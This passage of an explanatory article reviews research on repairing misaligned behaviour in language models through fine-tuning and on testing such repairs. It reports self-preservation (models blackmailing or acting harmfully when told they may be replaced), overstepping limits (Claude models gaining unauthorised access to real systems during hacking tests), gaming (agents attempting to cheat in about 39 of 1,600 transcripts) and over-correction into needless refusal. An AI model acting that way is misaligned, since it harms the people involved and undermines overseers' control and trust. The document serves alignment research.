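|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Scenarios like the tests, filtered responses | about 30 million | 15% |
| Scenarios like the tests, responses with more ethical reasoning | about 29 million | 3% |
| The same, larger set | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Difficult advice | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice set therefore matched the largest set of test-like scenarios with about one twenty-eighth of the tokens. But those 3 million tokens took more work to produce. Claude drafted each prompt, revised it, and wrote a response under instructions to follow its constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave and why. Claude then compared the response with the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote it.

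The final rewrite accounted for most of the improvement. Without it, misbehaviour was 19%, hardly better than with no training. Skipping the prompt revision raised misbehaviour only to 2%, a change within the margin of error. Choosing situations unlike the test was therefore not enough by itself. As with the attempts to remove unwanted behaviour from SFT data, the wording of the responses mattered more than the choice of prompts.

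### Why unlike data gives stronger evidence

A good test score after training on near-copies of the test is hard to interpret. The model may have learned something general about ethics, or only how to handle stories about shutdowns and compromising emails. Suppose the chance of a good score is 95% if the lesson was general and 90% if it was narrow. The score is then almost no evidence of which lesson the model learned. If the model is instead trained on examples of giving advice, a narrow lesson would seldom help with the blackmail test. If the chances are now 80% for a general lesson and 10% for a narrow one, a good score favours the general lesson by eight to one.

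Results from Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers a wider range of misbehaviour, support this reasoning. Training on the test-like scenarios greatly improved blackmail scores but did not reduce misalignment on this assessment. The model trained on difficult advice did best overall of the models compared, although on an older version of the assessment. Similarly, among released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on test-like scenarios and almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. Those two models differ in many other ways, so the experimental comparison is better evidence.

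Even so, the advice data was related to the fault. The researchers started its design from a summary of the behaviour that worried them, an AI taking extreme action to advance its own interests. The conversations differ from the tests in form, but both are about breaking rules to reach a goal. Kutasov and colleagues also compared many versions of their datasets on the blackmail, sabotage and framing tests. Some of the best version's advantage on those tests could be luck, which makes the separate assessment more important.

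Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Haiku 4.5 was one of the two released models trained on test-like scenarios, and later models' pretraining data may have included discussion of the test. Kutasov and colleagues used older models in their experiments partly to rule out that kind of pretraining exposure.

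### Repair or a return to an earlier character?

Reversing emergent misalignment takes even less data. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it further on secure code. After 35 updates at batch size four, or 140 examples, only 0.1% of its answers to the test questions were misaligned, a single ambiguous case. The paper itself gives the number of examples as 120 in one place and 200 in another.

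Correct health advice worked almost as well, leaving 0.5% of answers misaligned after the same number of updates. So, as with difficult advice, the repair examples didn't have to be about the original subject. But the model trained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one trained on secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that data on the original subject reverses more of what the model learned, while data on other subjects mainly stops the bad behaviour from spreading.

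GPT-4o probably didn't learn how to be a decent assistant from 140 examples. If bad data strengthens a malicious character that the model had already learned, a little good data could be enough to bring back the usual one. The bad habits might then remain in the model. On a wider set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour were still above their original level after 180 updates. Code-like prompts also still brought out misalignment in Dubiński and colleagues' models after training on good data.

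For the blackmail fault, Claude may have had no earlier good behaviour to return to, since its safety training had hardly covered work with tools. But it already behaved well in conversation, and the advice data may have taught it to act as the same character when working alone. The effect of the AI's name fits this explanation. If the explanation is right, a small repair set might do much less for a model that has never learned the desired character. Wang and colleagues limit their claim to emergent misalignment and don't expect light fine-tuning to fix every fault.

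### Documents that change what examples teach

Training a model on documents before fine-tuning can change what it learns from the same fine-tuning examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two copies of Llama 3.1 8B on identical conversations in which the assistant prefers some cheeses to others, such as cream cheese to Brie. Beforehand, one copy had trained on documents explaining these preferences as a liking for affordable things, and the other on documents explaining them as a liking for American things. After fine-tuning, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art and transport, and the second took more pro-American political positions.

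Cheese preferences are consistent with either value, so the examples alone can't determine which one the model should learn. Repair examples have the same problem, because responses that refuse to blackmail an engineer could reflect either respect for other people or a rule about engineers.

Li and colleagues then applied the method to scenarios like Anthropic's, in which an email agent learns that it may be replaced. The documents explained why a model should accept this, and the fine-tuning examples were simple conversations. Training on both reduced the rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5% for Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% for Qwen3-32B. Fine-tuning alone on conversations that included written reasoning left the rates at 48% and 14%.

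The documents also reduced the number of fine-tuning examples needed by a factor of 10 to 60, not counting the 41 million tokens in the documents themselves. On Qwen3-32B, fine-tuning alone caught up when it had enough examples that included reasoning, and both methods brought misbehaviour close to zero. The fine-tuning conversations were unlike the test, but the documents addressed self-preservation directly, so the training as a whole was closer to the test than the conversations were.

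This work also gives a cleaner test of whether reasons help. Li and colleagues wrote three versions of a document with the same five rules. One gave only the rules, one also explained the values behind them, and one matched that length with more detailed rules instead. Both longer versions reduced misbehaviour, but explanations better prevented one fault, in which a model reinterprets its safety rules to justify harm. On Qwen2.5-32B, the rate of this fault fell from 20% to 2% with explanations and to 12% with more rules.

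Kutasov and colleagues used a similar approach with documents about Claude's constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs. This lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a smaller model, the benefit of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. However, the model gave different answers when asked about its own beliefs and about Claude's, so it had not fully taken on the character in the documents.

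Training on documents can also create faults that appear only after further fine-tuning. Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Couplings*, wrote 1,000 documents about a character called Ducky, who explains science like a playful rubber duck and discourages people from having friends. Training on the documents alone didn't make the models discourage friendship. But after the researchers fine-tuned the models on rubber-duck explanations of science, which never mentioned friendship, the models began urging users to let their friendships drift away.

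Across three such characters and two models, the second behaviour appeared in 23% to 93% of responses. Fine-tuning on a similar but different behaviour, tried in only one of the models, produced a rate of at most 10%. A developer could therefore test a model thoroughly after document training, find nothing wrong, and still see it misbehave after a harmless update.

### Evidence that repairs stay narrow

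Seven months after Kutasov and colleagues published their results, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, gave a less hopeful assessment. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This assessment is compatible with the result for difficult advice, but it suggests that such results are not typical.

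More evidence came in the summer of 2026, when Claude models undergoing tests of their hacking ability gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes this partly to poor operational security and partly to two alignment faults, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The second fault is close to what the blackmail test was meant to detect. The conditions were not normal, because the models were running without their usual safeguards against hacking. Still, the perfect blackmail scores that Anthropic had reported in May were a poor predictor of how its models would behave in a different kind of task.

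### What a repair test should include

Held-out situations should differ from the repair examples in subject, format and the model's role, and the people designing the repair shouldn't see the results until they have finished. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) give an example in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. They had Claude agents design repairs for ten faults, such as deception and sycophancy, by repeatedly training a model and checking its scores. In one run, the agents made more than 150 attempts to reduce deception. With so many attempts, the best score will somewhat overstate how well the repair works, so the researchers also tested the best repairs on a benchmark the agents had not used, in simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger, and found that they still worked.

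Even a held-out test is useless if its answers leak. Anthropic reports in its summary of the project that a monitor found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 agent transcripts.

The test also has to be large enough to detect rare misbehaviour. If a model misbehaves in 1% of runs, there is about a 5% chance that 300 independent runs will show no misbehaviour. Scoring should depend mainly on what the model does, because a model trained on ethical explanations will probably write good ones whether or not they determine its actions.

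A repaired model may behave better late in a long conversation only because its own earlier replies were better. To control for this, Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, give the original and fine-tuned models the same conversation history and compare what they do next. They found that simply rejecting Gemma 3 27B's answers made it more likely to break rules, so tests of a repair should include some that begin after a series of failures.

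**Unrelated abilities**, such as mathematics, programming and ordinary tool use, need separate tests. Any fine-tuning can cause some damage, so it helps to compare the repaired model with a control model trained on neutral data for the same number of updates. The agents' repairs had to preserve general ability, but Anthropic acknowledges that it checked only a limited set of skills chosen in advance. It also didn't test whether the repairs would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which developers planning further training would need to know.

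Over-correction is easiest to find with legitimate requests that resemble the original failure. After a repair for blackmail, an email agent should still be willing to report real fraud to the right person or send a firm but lawful warning about an unpaid bill. The difficult advice data gives some reason to check, because Claude declined to recommend a number when the power-grid architect asked what percentage of the network automated defences should be allowed to disrupt. That may be wise for a power grid, but a model that learned the habit too broadly would also avoid suggesting an amount when someone asks how much to spend on a bicycle.
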